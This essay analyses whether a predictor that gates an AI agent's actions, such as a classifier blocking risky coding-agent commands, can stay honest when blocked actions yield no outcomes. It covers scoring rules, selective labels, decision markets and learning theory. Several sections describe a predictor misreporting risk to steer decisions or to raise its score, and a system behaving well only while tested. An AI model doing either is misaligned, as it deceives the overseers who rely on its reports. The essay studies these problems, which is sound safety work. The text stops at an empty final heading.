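# Whether a predictor that gates actions can stay honest about the outcomes of blocked actions

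## How a predictor gates actions, and what honesty means

A gate is a rule that runs or blocks a proposed action according to a predictor's report of how likely the action is to cause harm. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer, to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a project's code). The agent proposes a command that would delete a batch of branches from the team's shared server. Before the command runs, a second model, the predictor, reads it and reports a 30% chance of harm. The operator has set the threshold at 10%, so the gate blocks the command. If the report had been 4%, the command would have run, and the team would have learned within days whether anyone still needed those branches. Because the command was blocked, the record doesn't show whether 30% was about right or far too high, or whether it was the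 predictor's actual estimate.

The vague request and the deletion come from an incident log at the AI company Anthropic, while the percentages are a worked example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate meant to stop such commands. A classifier first gives each risky command a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the ones it flagged. Anthropic made this gate the default for new sessions on several paid plans from August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A gate like this on an AI system's actions or outputs is called a guardrail.

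A yes-or-no classifier keeps its threshold inside the model, but other designs make it explicit. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor for agents built on language models, estimates the probability that a run will stay safe and steps in when that probability falls below a limit the user sets. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes the Scientist AI, a predictor without goals of its own that would reject another system's output when the estimated risk is too high. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for checking each action as it comes, because tests before release are spot checks and a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

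The predictor reports a probability of harm p, but the probability it believes is q. The outcome h is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. An action runs when p is below the threshold τ, which is 0.10 in the running example. The predictor receives a score of c for a blocked action, and ε is the chance that an action runs even though the gate would block it.

All the probabilities concern what happens *if the command runs*. The condition matters because a predictor asked only "will this command cause harm?" could conclude that the probability is close to zero, since the gate will block the command and a blocked command harms nobody.

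### Scores that reward honest reports

A scoring rule turns a report and an outcome into a number, which can serve to pay a human forecaster or to train a model. The Brier score, in the form where higher is better, is

score = −(p − h)²

A report of 0.3 scores −0.49 if harm follows and −0.09 if it does not. The table compares the honest report of a predictor that believes the chance of harm is 0.3 with one lower report and one higher report. The averages weight the harm column by 0.3 and the no-harm column by 0.7.

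| Report p | Score if harm | Score if no harm | Average when q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.16 | −0.22 |

Shading the report in either direction costs 0.01. The same holds for every belief, as a few lines of algebra show. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook treatment, starts from the same expected score:

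expected score = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²
= −(p² − 2pq + q)
= −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The last term does not contain p, so the predictor's report does not affect it. The term before it is zero when p = q and negative otherwise. The honest report, p = q, is therefore the only one that maximizes the expected score, and a report that misses q by d lowers the expected score by d².

A score with this property is called strictly proper. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines the term with penalties instead of rewards, so the expected penalty is lowest only when the forecaster quotes the distribution they believe. The logarithmic score, which is ln p if harm occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not, is strictly proper too.

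The idea came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing scores encouraged forecasters to "hedge" or "play the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. His score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. In his ten-day example, it rained on three days. Forecasting 0.3 every day would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 0.2 every day would have scored 0.44, both exactly twice the losses in the table above. The real forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19. The score therefore also rewards telling rainy days from dry ones, which is a separate skill from reporting honestly.

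### Honest, calibrated, accurate

A report is honest when it equals the predictor's belief, even if that belief is inaccurate. A predictor is calibrated when a fraction p of the cases to which it gives probability p turn out to be harmful. It is accurate to the extent that its reports are close to the outcomes, high before harm and low otherwise, and the average Brier score is one measure of this. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished honesty from accuracy, using "consistency" for the match between a forecast and the forecaster's judgment and "quality" for the match between a forecast and the weather.

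An example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose 200 commands all run, so every outcome is recorded. Half are edits to configuration files, of which 2 do harm, and half are deletions of shared branches, of which 30 do harm. The overall harm rate is 16%.

| Beliefs | Reports | Honest | Calibrated | Average Brier score | What a gate at τ = 0.10 would block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| edits 0.02, deletions 0.30 | the same | yes | yes | −0.115 | deletions |
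| edits 0.02, deletions 0.30 | 0.16 for everything | no | yes | −0.134 | everything |
| 0.16 for everything | the same | yes | yes | −0.134 | everything |
| edits 0.02, deletions 0.05 | the same | yes | no | −0.146 | nothing |
| edits 0.02, deletions 0.05 | edits 0.02, deletions 0.30 | no | yes | −0.115 | deletions |

A predictor that reports a 0.16 chance of an accident for every action is honest if it cannot tell an edit from a deletion, and dishonest if it can. Comparing its reports with outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases, because the reports are identical and outcomes do not reveal what the predictor believes. An honest predictor can also be unsafe. One that sincerely puts the risk of a deletion at 0.05 lets all hundred deletions through, resulting in thirty accidents, while one that holds the same mistaken belief but inflates its report happens to give the right number.

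Calibration can be measured from a record of outcomes, but the usual measure can score an honest predictor worse than one that withholds what it knows. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) explains why. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups cases by the reported number and averages the gap between that number and the observed frequency. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If a predictor ignores what it knows and always reports 0.5, its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If it reports each true probability, every case gets a different number, so each group holds a single case whose frequency is 0 or 1, and the error is at least 1/3. The paper finds that all the calibration measures then known also reward a constant answer, and it constructs one that the true probabilities do minimise. The squared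 error behind the Brier score doesn't have this defect, but it doesn't isolate calibration either, because a perfectly calibrated report of 0.3 still has an average squared error of 0.21, however large the sample.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a language model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, and count a contradiction as a lie. They measure accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those with more training compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). These models are old now and the numbers should not be assumed to hold for newer ones, but the study shows that accuracy and honesty need not improve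 together. The procedure may not work for a predictor that gates actions, because it requires neutral questions, and a predictor whose every answer decides whether an action runs may never face one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between truthfulness, which is saying what is true, and honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true. Limited knowledge can prevent a system from being truthful, but never from being honest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses "honest" more broadly, to describe a predictor that is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", with outputs that don't depend on the effects they will have. That is a reasonable standard for a guardrail, but the narrow sense is more useful for analyzing a gate, because a gate can damage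 honesty and calibration separately and in different ways.

### What the gate changes

The argument for the Brier score took for granted that h would become known. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, make the condition explicit: every strictly proper scoring rule needs someone to observe the outcome correctly. Behind a gate that holds for only some of the reports, and the score becomes

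score = −(p − h)² if p < τ, when the action runs
score = c if p ≥ τ, when the gate blocks it

The lower line no longer contains the outcome h, so every report from 0.10 to 1 earns the same c, whatever the command would have done. The predictor's report determines which line applies, and therefore whether that report is tested.

Scoring can give a predictor an incentive to misreport. If c is better than the score the predictor expects from a test, it can avoid the test and receive c by reporting above τ. If c is worse, it can avoid c by reporting below τ. This doesn't require any scheming, because training adjusts a model towards whatever reports have earned higher scores, including misreports. The problem goes back to decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Policy Markets* in April 1996. In these markets, people bet on what would follow from each of several policies,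 the prices guide the choice of policy, and the market cancels the bets on any policy not chosen. Computer scientists have since proved impossibility theorems about scores in that setting. Guardrails on AI agents raise the problem again, with a model in place of the bettors and a command in place of the policy.

A predictor can also be wrong about blocked actions without any incentive to misreport. Suppose its sincere estimate is that deleting a shared branch does harm 40% of the time, when the true figure is 4%. The gate blocks the deletions, so no outcomes arrive to correct the estimate, and it stays at 40%. An underestimate is easier to correct. If the predictor estimates 5% when the true figure is 30%, the gate allows the deletions, and the predictor can learn from the resulting accidents as long as its training uses that record. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data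 that includes outcomes only for the cases an earlier decision let through.

Anthropic reports that when the gate in Claude Code blocks a command, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. If it takes the safer way, the record contains the outcome of that alternative, so the outcome of the blocked command is still unknown.

Learning theory models this problem as apple tasting, in which a learner sorts apples and can find out whether one is good only by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to work by Helmbold and others in 2000 and studies a version in which the learner sees the true label only when it predicts "1". For a gate, predicting "1" means letting the command run. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also picks which item to judge next, but it still gets no feedback after predicting "0".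 The apple taster lacks evidence but has no reason to lie, whereas bettors in a decision market may know exactly what each policy would do and earn more by saying otherwise.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other. If an operator finds a scoring rule under which honest reports always score best, a predictor that believes the 40% figure will still honestly report 0.40, and the gate will still block harmless deletions. If the operator instead replays ten thousand deletions on a copy of the server and trains the predictor on the results, the predictor will have strong evidence for 4%, but reporting 0.40 will still score better if c is higher than the score it expects from a test. In both cases, an outside observer would see the same run of blocked deletions, each with a reported 0.40.

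## What approved actions reveal about blocked ones

Even for an honest predictor, the obvious source of data to learn from is the log of actions that ran. Suppose that before the gate existed, a human reviewer checked 1,000 similar proposals to delete branches. The reviewer approved 800, of which 8 did harm, and blocked the other 200. Suppose also that 60 of those 200 would have done harm, although the company has no way of knowing that number.

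| Proposals | Number | Harmful if run | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Stopped | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 68 | 6.8% |

The harm rate among executed actions in the log is 1%, which estimates P(h = 1 | run). If the company had made every proposed action run, the rate would have been 6.8%. This higher rate is the interventional probability, P(h = 1 | do(run)), the chance of harm if someone makes the action run, whatever the reviewer would have decided. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) explains "do" as replacing whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value. Here, it replaces the reviewer's decision with "run".

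A gate needs the interventional probability because it decides whether the action goes ahead. Suppose the company replaces the reviewer with a predictor that has learned from the log that such deletions do harm 1% of the time. With the threshold at 10%, the gate approves all 1,000 proposals, and the company has 68 accidents instead of the 8 it had with the reviewer. This happens even though the predictor is honest and its 1% estimate matches the recorded outcomes.

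*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates how often harm follows in cases of a given kind that a human chose to let through, not how often it would follow in all cases of that kind.

### When the two probabilities agree

The two probabilities agree when the reviewer's decision carries no information about harm beyond what the predictor can see. Suppose the log also records whether anyone has worked on a branch in the past month. Splitting the same 1,000 proposals that way might give this:

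| Branches | Passed | Harmful | Stopped | Would have been harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 780 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Active | 20 | 8 (40%) | 150 | 60 (40%) |

Within each row, passed and stopped proposals are equally dangerous. Statisticians call this condition selection on observables, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that it makes the unseen outcomes "missing at random" in the sense used for gaps in survey data. An analyst can therefore take the 40% harm rate among the 20 active branches that the reviewer passed and apply it to all 170 active branches. This gives 68 harmful proposals, or 6.8%, without using the outcome of any stopped proposal.

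The calculation can fail in two ways. The reviewer might have telephoned the owners of the active branches and approved deleting only the 20 whose owners no longer needed them. Those 20 would be safer to delete than the other 150, but the log doesn't record the calls. Alternatively, the reviewer might have blocked the deletion of all 170 active branches. The log would then contain 780 harmless deletions of inactive branches and no outcomes for active ones.

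With an automatic gate, the predictor's report alone decides what runs, so the decision can't depend on a telephone call or anything else the predictor didn't see. For each kind of command that runs, the harm rate in the log is therefore the interventional probability. But the gate also blocks every command of any kind that the predictor puts above τ, so the log never contains outcomes for those kinds, which a human reviewer might have blocked only out of habit.

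### Harm compared with what?

The interventional probability covers only what happens if the action runs, but blocking an action has consequences too. Suppose an agent proposes to restart a database that is running out of memory. The restart has a 20% chance of causing an outage, but without it the database has a 50% chance of crashing. A gate with a 10% threshold blocks the restart and so raises the risk of an outage from 20% to 50%. If the predictor instead reported the *change* in risk, a fall of 30 percentage points, the gate would allow the restart.

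The change in risk requires a baseline, which has to specify what the agent does after a block. The agent might try a gentler command, ask the user or give up, and the 50% could be a different number in each case. The baseline is simpler for deleting a branch. It is close to zero, because a branch that stays on the server harms nobody.

Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* uses a medical example to show what happens when a prediction leaves the baseline unstated. Developers built a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital, and found that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that admitted only patients with high predicted risk would have sent the asthmatics home. The prediction was accurate for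 the care these patients had received, but the doctors needed to know what would happen without it. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting the outcome under each available option, which for a gate means one prediction for running the action and another for blocking it.

Knowing how often things go wrong with and without an action still doesn't settle how often the action makes them worse. In the database example, the failed restarts may all happen on machines that would have crashed anyway, so that restarting never makes matters worse, or all on machines that would have survived, so that it makes matters worse 20% of the time. Both possibilities fit the figures of 20% and 50%, and an experiment couldn't distinguish them, because nobody can both restart a machine and leave it alone. Operators therefore have to write the baseline into the question. They can't recover it later by watching the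 system, since Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI system's behaviour alone doesn't reveal how harmful it takes its own decisions to be.

### The dispute over decision markets

Gaps like the one between 1% and 6.8% have long been a known problem in decision markets, which refund every bet on an option that isn't chosen. Hanson called the problem decision selection bias in his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets*. If traders think the people deciding will use information the traders lack, prices can contradict what the traders know.

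His later post *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only a range of possible share prices with and without the executive, and dismissal is better on average over that range. The board knows the true pair of prices and keeps the executive only when that is the better choice. The price for "keep" therefore averages over only the cases where keeping is better, so market prices can favour keeping an executive the company should dismiss. Hanson thinks such cases are rare. He argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect, so his remedy is to let insiders trade, announce when the decision will be made, and read the prices just before then.

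The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that the problem is much more general (futarchy is Hanson's name for government by decision markets). Suppose you think a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. You would pay about 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 for heads. Now suppose that after you buy, a computer scans the coin, and the bet goes ahead only if the true chance of heads is at least 50%. With that rule, you should pay at least 50 cents, because you get a refund if the chance is lower.

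With two coins, even the ranking can be wrong. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. Whichever coin has the higher price will be flipped. A is the better coin, but B's contract is worth more to a trader who expects others to learn which side B lands on. If that side is tails, B's price will fall, B won't be flipped, and the trader will get a refund. Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, set up this market with play money, and the truth about coin B would be revealed a day before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts that traders soon pushed coin B to 90%.

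The coin example also applies to commands. Suppose a predictor is scored only on commands that run, and a human reviews each command after the predictor has reported. A database migration fails 40% of the time for reasons nobody can check beforehand, and the reviewer approves it because the team needs it. A downloaded script has a 41% chance of being malicious and a 59% chance of being harmless, and the reviewer can tell which by reading it. The script runs only when it is harmless, so a predictor that learns from executed commands will report a failure probability close to zero for the script and 0.40 for the migration, even though the script would be more dangerous than the migration if someone ran it unread.

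Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this. Suppose two predictors both expect the reviewer to pass 800 of the 1,000 deletions and 8 of those to do harm. One believes that 60 of the 200 stopped deletions would have done harm, and the other believes that none would. Their interventional probabilities of harm are 6.8% and 0.8%. If the payment depends on the outcome when an action runs and is a refund when it doesn't, any given report has the same expected payment for both predictors, so the payment can't give them a reason to report different probabilities.

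One commenter replied that the coin argument fails for a bid large enough to trigger the flip, because the bidder then loses the refund that made overpaying safe. On this view, markets can still rank the best option first, even though they misprice options that are unlikely to win. The objection matters for a gate, where a single predictor's report determines whether the command runs, and it makes the question one about incentives.

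Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, conceded that the coin prices are badly biased and blamed a particular sequence: traders set a price, new information arrives, and only then does someone decide. He also took up a harder version that Dynomight had devised, in which each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out. The bias now lasts until the moment of decision. If traders expect B to stay ahead until then, a fair price u for its contract satisfies

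u = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41u)

Half the time, the market closes suddenly and B is flipped with its bias still unknown. The other half, its bias is revealed first, and then either B pays $1 or the trader gets back the price paid, u. The break-even value of u is about 74 cents, although the coin is worth only 59. Hanson proposes fixing this by opening a new market each time a decision could be made, with "wait" as one of the options.

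The Manifold newsletter was milder, comparing the coin market to a gerrymandered election because it is a contrived case that needs exactly known odds, a market that settles itself, and a secret that comes out before the close. That may be a fair defence for governments, but it is weak for gates, where information routinely comes out late because a person reads the command after the predictor has scored it. The operator of a gate with human review can apply Hanson's remedy by giving the predictor whatever the reviewer will look at and asking for its report last.

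*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later essay, argues that the remedy is not enough even when the market alone decides. Suppose traders come to believe that only a prosperous country would approve a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Approval then becomes a sign of prosperity, contracts that pay if the bull is approved rise in price, and a wasteful statue gets built. This effect requires a group of traders who each learn something from the others' verdict, so it doesn't apply to a gate with one predictor. The evidence for it is also thin. The essay cites the carmaker Ford's internal markets on proposed car features, which priced weak features too high, but Ford may have cancelled some of those markets instead of settling them, which would also distort the record.

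### Selective labels in the bail courts

Courts offer far more data than markets do. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this kind of data and pointed out that the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York judges are supposed to weigh. The model gave the 1% of defendants it ranked riskiest a 62.6% chance of failing to appear. Judges had released 48.5% of that group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

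The study relies on being able to test a stricter rule, but not a looser one, on released defendants, whose behaviour is on record. To estimate what would have happened if a judge had jailed more people, a researcher subtracts the offences of the released defendants whom the new rule would have jailed. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants, and crime (here, failure to appear) was 18.7% lower. If they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 6.3 points.

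Looser release rules are harder to evaluate, because nobody saw how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded facts. On that basis, their model could have cut crime by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed 41.8% fewer people with no more crime. These figures depend on selection on observables, which the researchers call a strong assumption. It has some support, because a second model, built to imitate the judges using only the recorded facts, made better release decisions than the judges did. What the judges saw in court that wasn't in the file seems to have misled them more than it informed them.

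The same asymmetry holds for a gate. An operator can use the log to evaluate lowering τ from 0.10 to 0.05, because every command the stricter gate would pass has already run. But the log has no outcomes for the additional commands that would pass at 0.20.

*The Selective Labels Problem* compares a model with human deciders through a method called contraction, which doesn't require guessing any unseen outcomes. In the running example, a lenient colleague might see a similar 1,000 proposals and pass 900, with 25 accidents. Contraction starts with those 900 and removes the 100 that the predictor ranks as riskiest. If those 100 included 20 of the 25 accidents, the predictor would have passed 800 proposals with 5 accidents, compared with the strict reviewer's 8. The comparison can't go beyond the lenient reviewer's pass rate, because no reviewer has passed more than 900 proposals.

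Evaluators still make the mistake of judging all cases by the approved ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as judging a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the gap between two groups among accepted people is a flawed training target because it ignores any gap among the rejected. An operator makes the same mistake by comparing two teams' accident rates using only the commands that ran.

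### Where the gate always blocks

The bail data are so informative because judges are inconsistent, both with one another and in their own decisions. They released almost half of the riskiest defendants, which left a record of what such people do when released. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. A gate's predictor can be just as wrong about risk, but the gate never runs a command that the predictor rates above τ, so there is no record of what such commands do.

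If the gate always blocks a kind of command, the log would be the same whether every such command were harmless or every one were a disaster. In the running example, without any assumption about the 200 blocked proposals, the interventional probability for all 1,000 is between 0.8% (8/1,000) and 20.8% (208/1,000). If the company collects a million proposals instead of a thousand, it can estimate both ends of that range more precisely, but they will still be 20 percentage points apart, the share of proposals that never ran. For the blocked proposals alone, the range is 0 to 100%.

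The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to cases that were unlikely to get through. If one in ten cases of some kind gets through, each one that does counts ten times. If none gets through, there is nothing to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that standard corrections for selection often fail in this situation, even if the data include everything the decider knew. Bellot and colleagues' results on AI agents likewise assume that every decision has some chance of occurring, which rules out fully deterministic policies such as a gate with a fixed threshold.

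Any estimate for the blocked commands therefore requires an assumption from outside the log. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the most common assumption has two parts: outcomes must be missing at random given the recorded facts, and every kind of case must have some real chance of being approved. If both hold, the data yield a single value. If the decider saw things that the log omits, the paper can give only a range.

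Another approach assumes that reviewers vary in strictness and receive similar cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that a case one reviewer stops might have been passed by another. In the running example, the lenient reviewer passed 100 more proposals than the strict one and had 17 more accidents, so if the lenient reviewer passes everything the strict one would, the proposals they disagree about cause accidents 17% of the time. The outcomes of the 100 proposals that both would stop are still unobserved. One way to estimate them is to extend the trend. The accident rate among passed proposals is 1.0% at a pass rate of 80% and 2.8% at 90%, so a straight line reaches about 4.6% at 100%. The true figure is 6.8%, because the danger rises faster than the line. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms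 in Selected Data*, used the differences between New York bail judges to correct for missing outcomes and obtained more accurate predictions, so the approach can work. A company could imitate it if several teams set different thresholds for similar commands.

Expert judgment can also fill the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts' decisions when the experts are very confident, and from recorded outcomes otherwise. For a gate, this would mean treating a command that every reviewer has always stopped as harmful. That is prudent, but it treats the reviewers' shared opinion as data, so if they are all wrong about deletions, the predictor will be too. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support from a patient who seems beyond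 recovery, the patient dies, and the death is weak evidence that the forecast was right. The paper collects experts' opinions on what would have happened and scores models separately on these uncertain cases, so that the guesses don't mix with the known outcomes.

Sometimes we can still observe what a blocked action would have led to, or something close to it. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) studies automated trading on decentralised exchanges, where a program that declines a trade can keep watching the price. Similarly, if an agent is blocked from deleting a branch and nobody opens it for a year, the deletion would probably have done no harm. The paper distinguishes what one observes after a rejection from what would have happened otherwise. That distinction matters here too, since a colleague might open an old branch only because it is still there. Most blocked commands don't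 leave such evidence. For example, if an agent never sends an email, nobody can observe how the recipient would have taken it.

### Learning when only approval teaches

The lack of outcomes for blocked actions in the log would matter less if the gate could learn to decide well without them. The standard model for that question is apple tasting, in which the learner gets feedback only on what it accepts. Theorists measure success by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Raman and colleagues count a problem as learnable if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that average regret per round approaches zero.

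For a single class of commands, suppose an accident counts as a loss of 1 and a block as a loss of 0.10, the ratio at which a 10% threshold makes sense. The loss from blocking is then known without feedback, and the loss from running is observed whenever the gate runs a command. The loss from the chosen option is therefore always available, as in a two-armed bandit problem, which is named after a gambler choosing between two slot machines. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) gives the best possible regret for a bandit with K options as proportional to √(KT), compared with √(T ln K) for a learner that observes the loss from every option each time. With only two options, one-sided feedback therefore increases regret by a constant factor, and regret still grows only as √T.

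Learning can be harder when the learner must find a good rule among many. Raman and colleagues prove that if some rule in the collection fits every outcome perfectly, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds stays bounded, grows as √T or grows as T, depending on the collection. The √T case doesn't arise when the learner sees every outcome.

These guarantees apply to learners that sometimes try options they expect to be bad. A gate that always follows its current estimate doesn't do that. Suppose it estimates that a class of commands goes wrong at a rate of 0.20 when the true rate is 0.05. Each block incurs a loss of 0.10, while running the command would have incurred an average loss of 0.05, so the gate's regret grows by 0.05 per proposal. After 10,000 proposals its regret is 500, while √(2T) is about 141. After a million it is 50,000, against about 1,400. Bandit algorithms avoid this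 by continuing to try the option that looks worse. To do the same, a gate would have to deliberately run some commands that it would otherwise block.

### Which mistakes survive

Consider two classes of commands, each with a mistaken estimate, behind a gate with τ = 0.10.

| Class | Estimate | True rate | What the gate does | What happens to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old branches | 0.20 | 0.05 | blocks every one | stays at 0.20 |
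| Editing access permissions | 0.05 | 0.20 | runs them | rises until the gate blocks them |

The more evidence the second estimate is based on, the more slowly it rises. Suppose the 0.05 carries the weight of 1 accident in 20 past runs, and the predictor adds each new outcome to the tally. After ten more runs with two accidents, the tally is 3 in 30, the estimate reaches 0.10, and the gate starts to block. If the 0.05 had carried the weight of 10 accidents in 200 runs, the correction would have taken about a hundred more runs, with twenty accidents. The overestimate for old branches doesn't change, however many proposals are made.

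Chance has the same one-way effect on estimates that start out right. If a class has a true accident rate of 0.05 and an estimate of 0.05 with the weight of 20 runs, two accidents in the first ten runs are enough to raise the estimate to 0.10, where the gate blocks the class. About 9% of such classes will be blocked within ten runs through bad luck alone, and they will stay blocked. A lucky streak does no lasting damage, because the commands keep running and later outcomes correct the estimate.

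Zezulka and Genin observe the same pattern in public services. When officials withhold help because of a forecast of low risk and a bad result follows, people can at least see that something went wrong. But when a forecast of high risk brings about the bad result it predicted, officials can mistake this for confirmation. With a gate, an overestimate of risk can go uncorrected even without a bad result, because the blocked action never happens and so has no outcome to compare with the forecast.

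So without intervention, a gate tends to accumulate overestimates, at least among the errors that change its decisions. Errors in its reported estimates are less one-sided, because it also underestimates the risk of some blocked actions. For example, its estimate for permission edits is 0.10 when it starts blocking them, half the true rate of 0.20, and the estimate freezes there. The gate is right to block these edits, but anyone who reads its estimates as probabilities will underrate the danger, and if an operator later raises τ to 0.15, the gate will allow the edits again.

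The tendency also fails when the evidence comes from somewhere other than the gate's own decisions. A predictor trained on the human reviewer's log starts with a 1% estimate of harm, although 6.8% of the proposals are harmful, and it is most wrong about the proposals the reviewer stopped. It underestimates the risk, and the company discovers these errors through accidents.

Some commands are one of a kind, so no later run can correct their risk estimates. Suppose a hundred unrelated commands each have a true harm probability of 0.12, but noise leads the predictor to estimate 0.08 for half of them and 0.16 for the other half. The gate runs the fifty whose risk is underestimated and blocks the fifty whose risk is overestimated. The commands that run therefore cause harm 50% more often than predicted. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) lists this among the known effects of selection as the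 optimizer's curse, which means that anyone who picks the best of several noisy estimates should expect the outcome to be worse than estimated.

Errors about rare or delayed disasters also go uncorrected. If a class of commands causes a catastrophe once in a thousand runs and the predictor puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 61% chance that five hundred runs will pass without a catastrophe. A command that opens a security hole may be logged as harmless until an intruder finds the hole months later.

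Finally, the commands themselves may change as agents and their users learn what the gate allows. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a model whose deployment changes the population it judges, when outcomes are available only for the cases it accepts. The goal is a stable model, meaning one that remains the best choice given the data its own deployment produces. The paper constructs an example in which training only on accepted cases leads to a model arbitrarily far from that goal. Similarly, a class of commands that was dangerous when the gate first blocked it may have since become safe, or the reverse, but the predictor's estimate would stay the same because blocked commands produce no outcomes to learn from.

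## Whether the score rewards honest reports

A predictor that knew the exact risk of every blocked action would be of little use if it scored higher by reporting something else. To separate this problem from missing data, suppose that a single predictor holds a definite belief about every command and cares only about its expected score. It also knows the deterministic decision rule, which always maps the same reports to the same action. The score alone can give this predictor a motive to misreport. A predictor that also gains from the decision itself, like the experts in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), has a further motive.

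### Steering towards the predictable action

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010) gave the problem its standard form in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. An expert reports the chance of success for each of several actions, and a principal chooses one using a decision rule they both know in advance. The principal then sees whether the chosen action succeeds, and the expert receives a score that depends on the reports and that outcome. The most natural rule is the max rule, under which the principal chooses the action with the highest reported chance of success.

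In their example, the expert believes that one action has a 0.5 chance of success and the other 0.25. The score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened. If the expert is honest, the principal takes the better action, and the expected score is 1 + log₁₀ 0.5, or about 0.70. But suppose the expert reports 0.2 for the better action and an honest 0.25 for the worse one. The principal takes the worse one, and the expert expects

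0.25 × (1 + log₁₀ 0.25) + 0.75 × (1 + log₁₀ 0.75) ≈ 0.756

The expert earns more by giving a false forecast that halves the principal's chance of success. Nobody will find out that the 0.2 was false, because that action was blocked, and the forecast for the action that went ahead was honest.

Steering can score better than honesty under the Brier score as well as the logarithmic score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) reworks the example with the Brier score and gets −0.25 for honesty against about −0.19 for steering. Even an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. A weather forecaster can't reduce this penalty, because the forecast doesn't change the weather, but an expert whose reports choose the action can reduce it by steering the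 principal towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict.

The effect can be large when there are many possible outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare a best action that leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability and one that is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score, an honest forecast scores 1/m on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. With ten outcomes, an honest expert therefore scores ten times as much on average by recommending the bad action.

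### What no score can do

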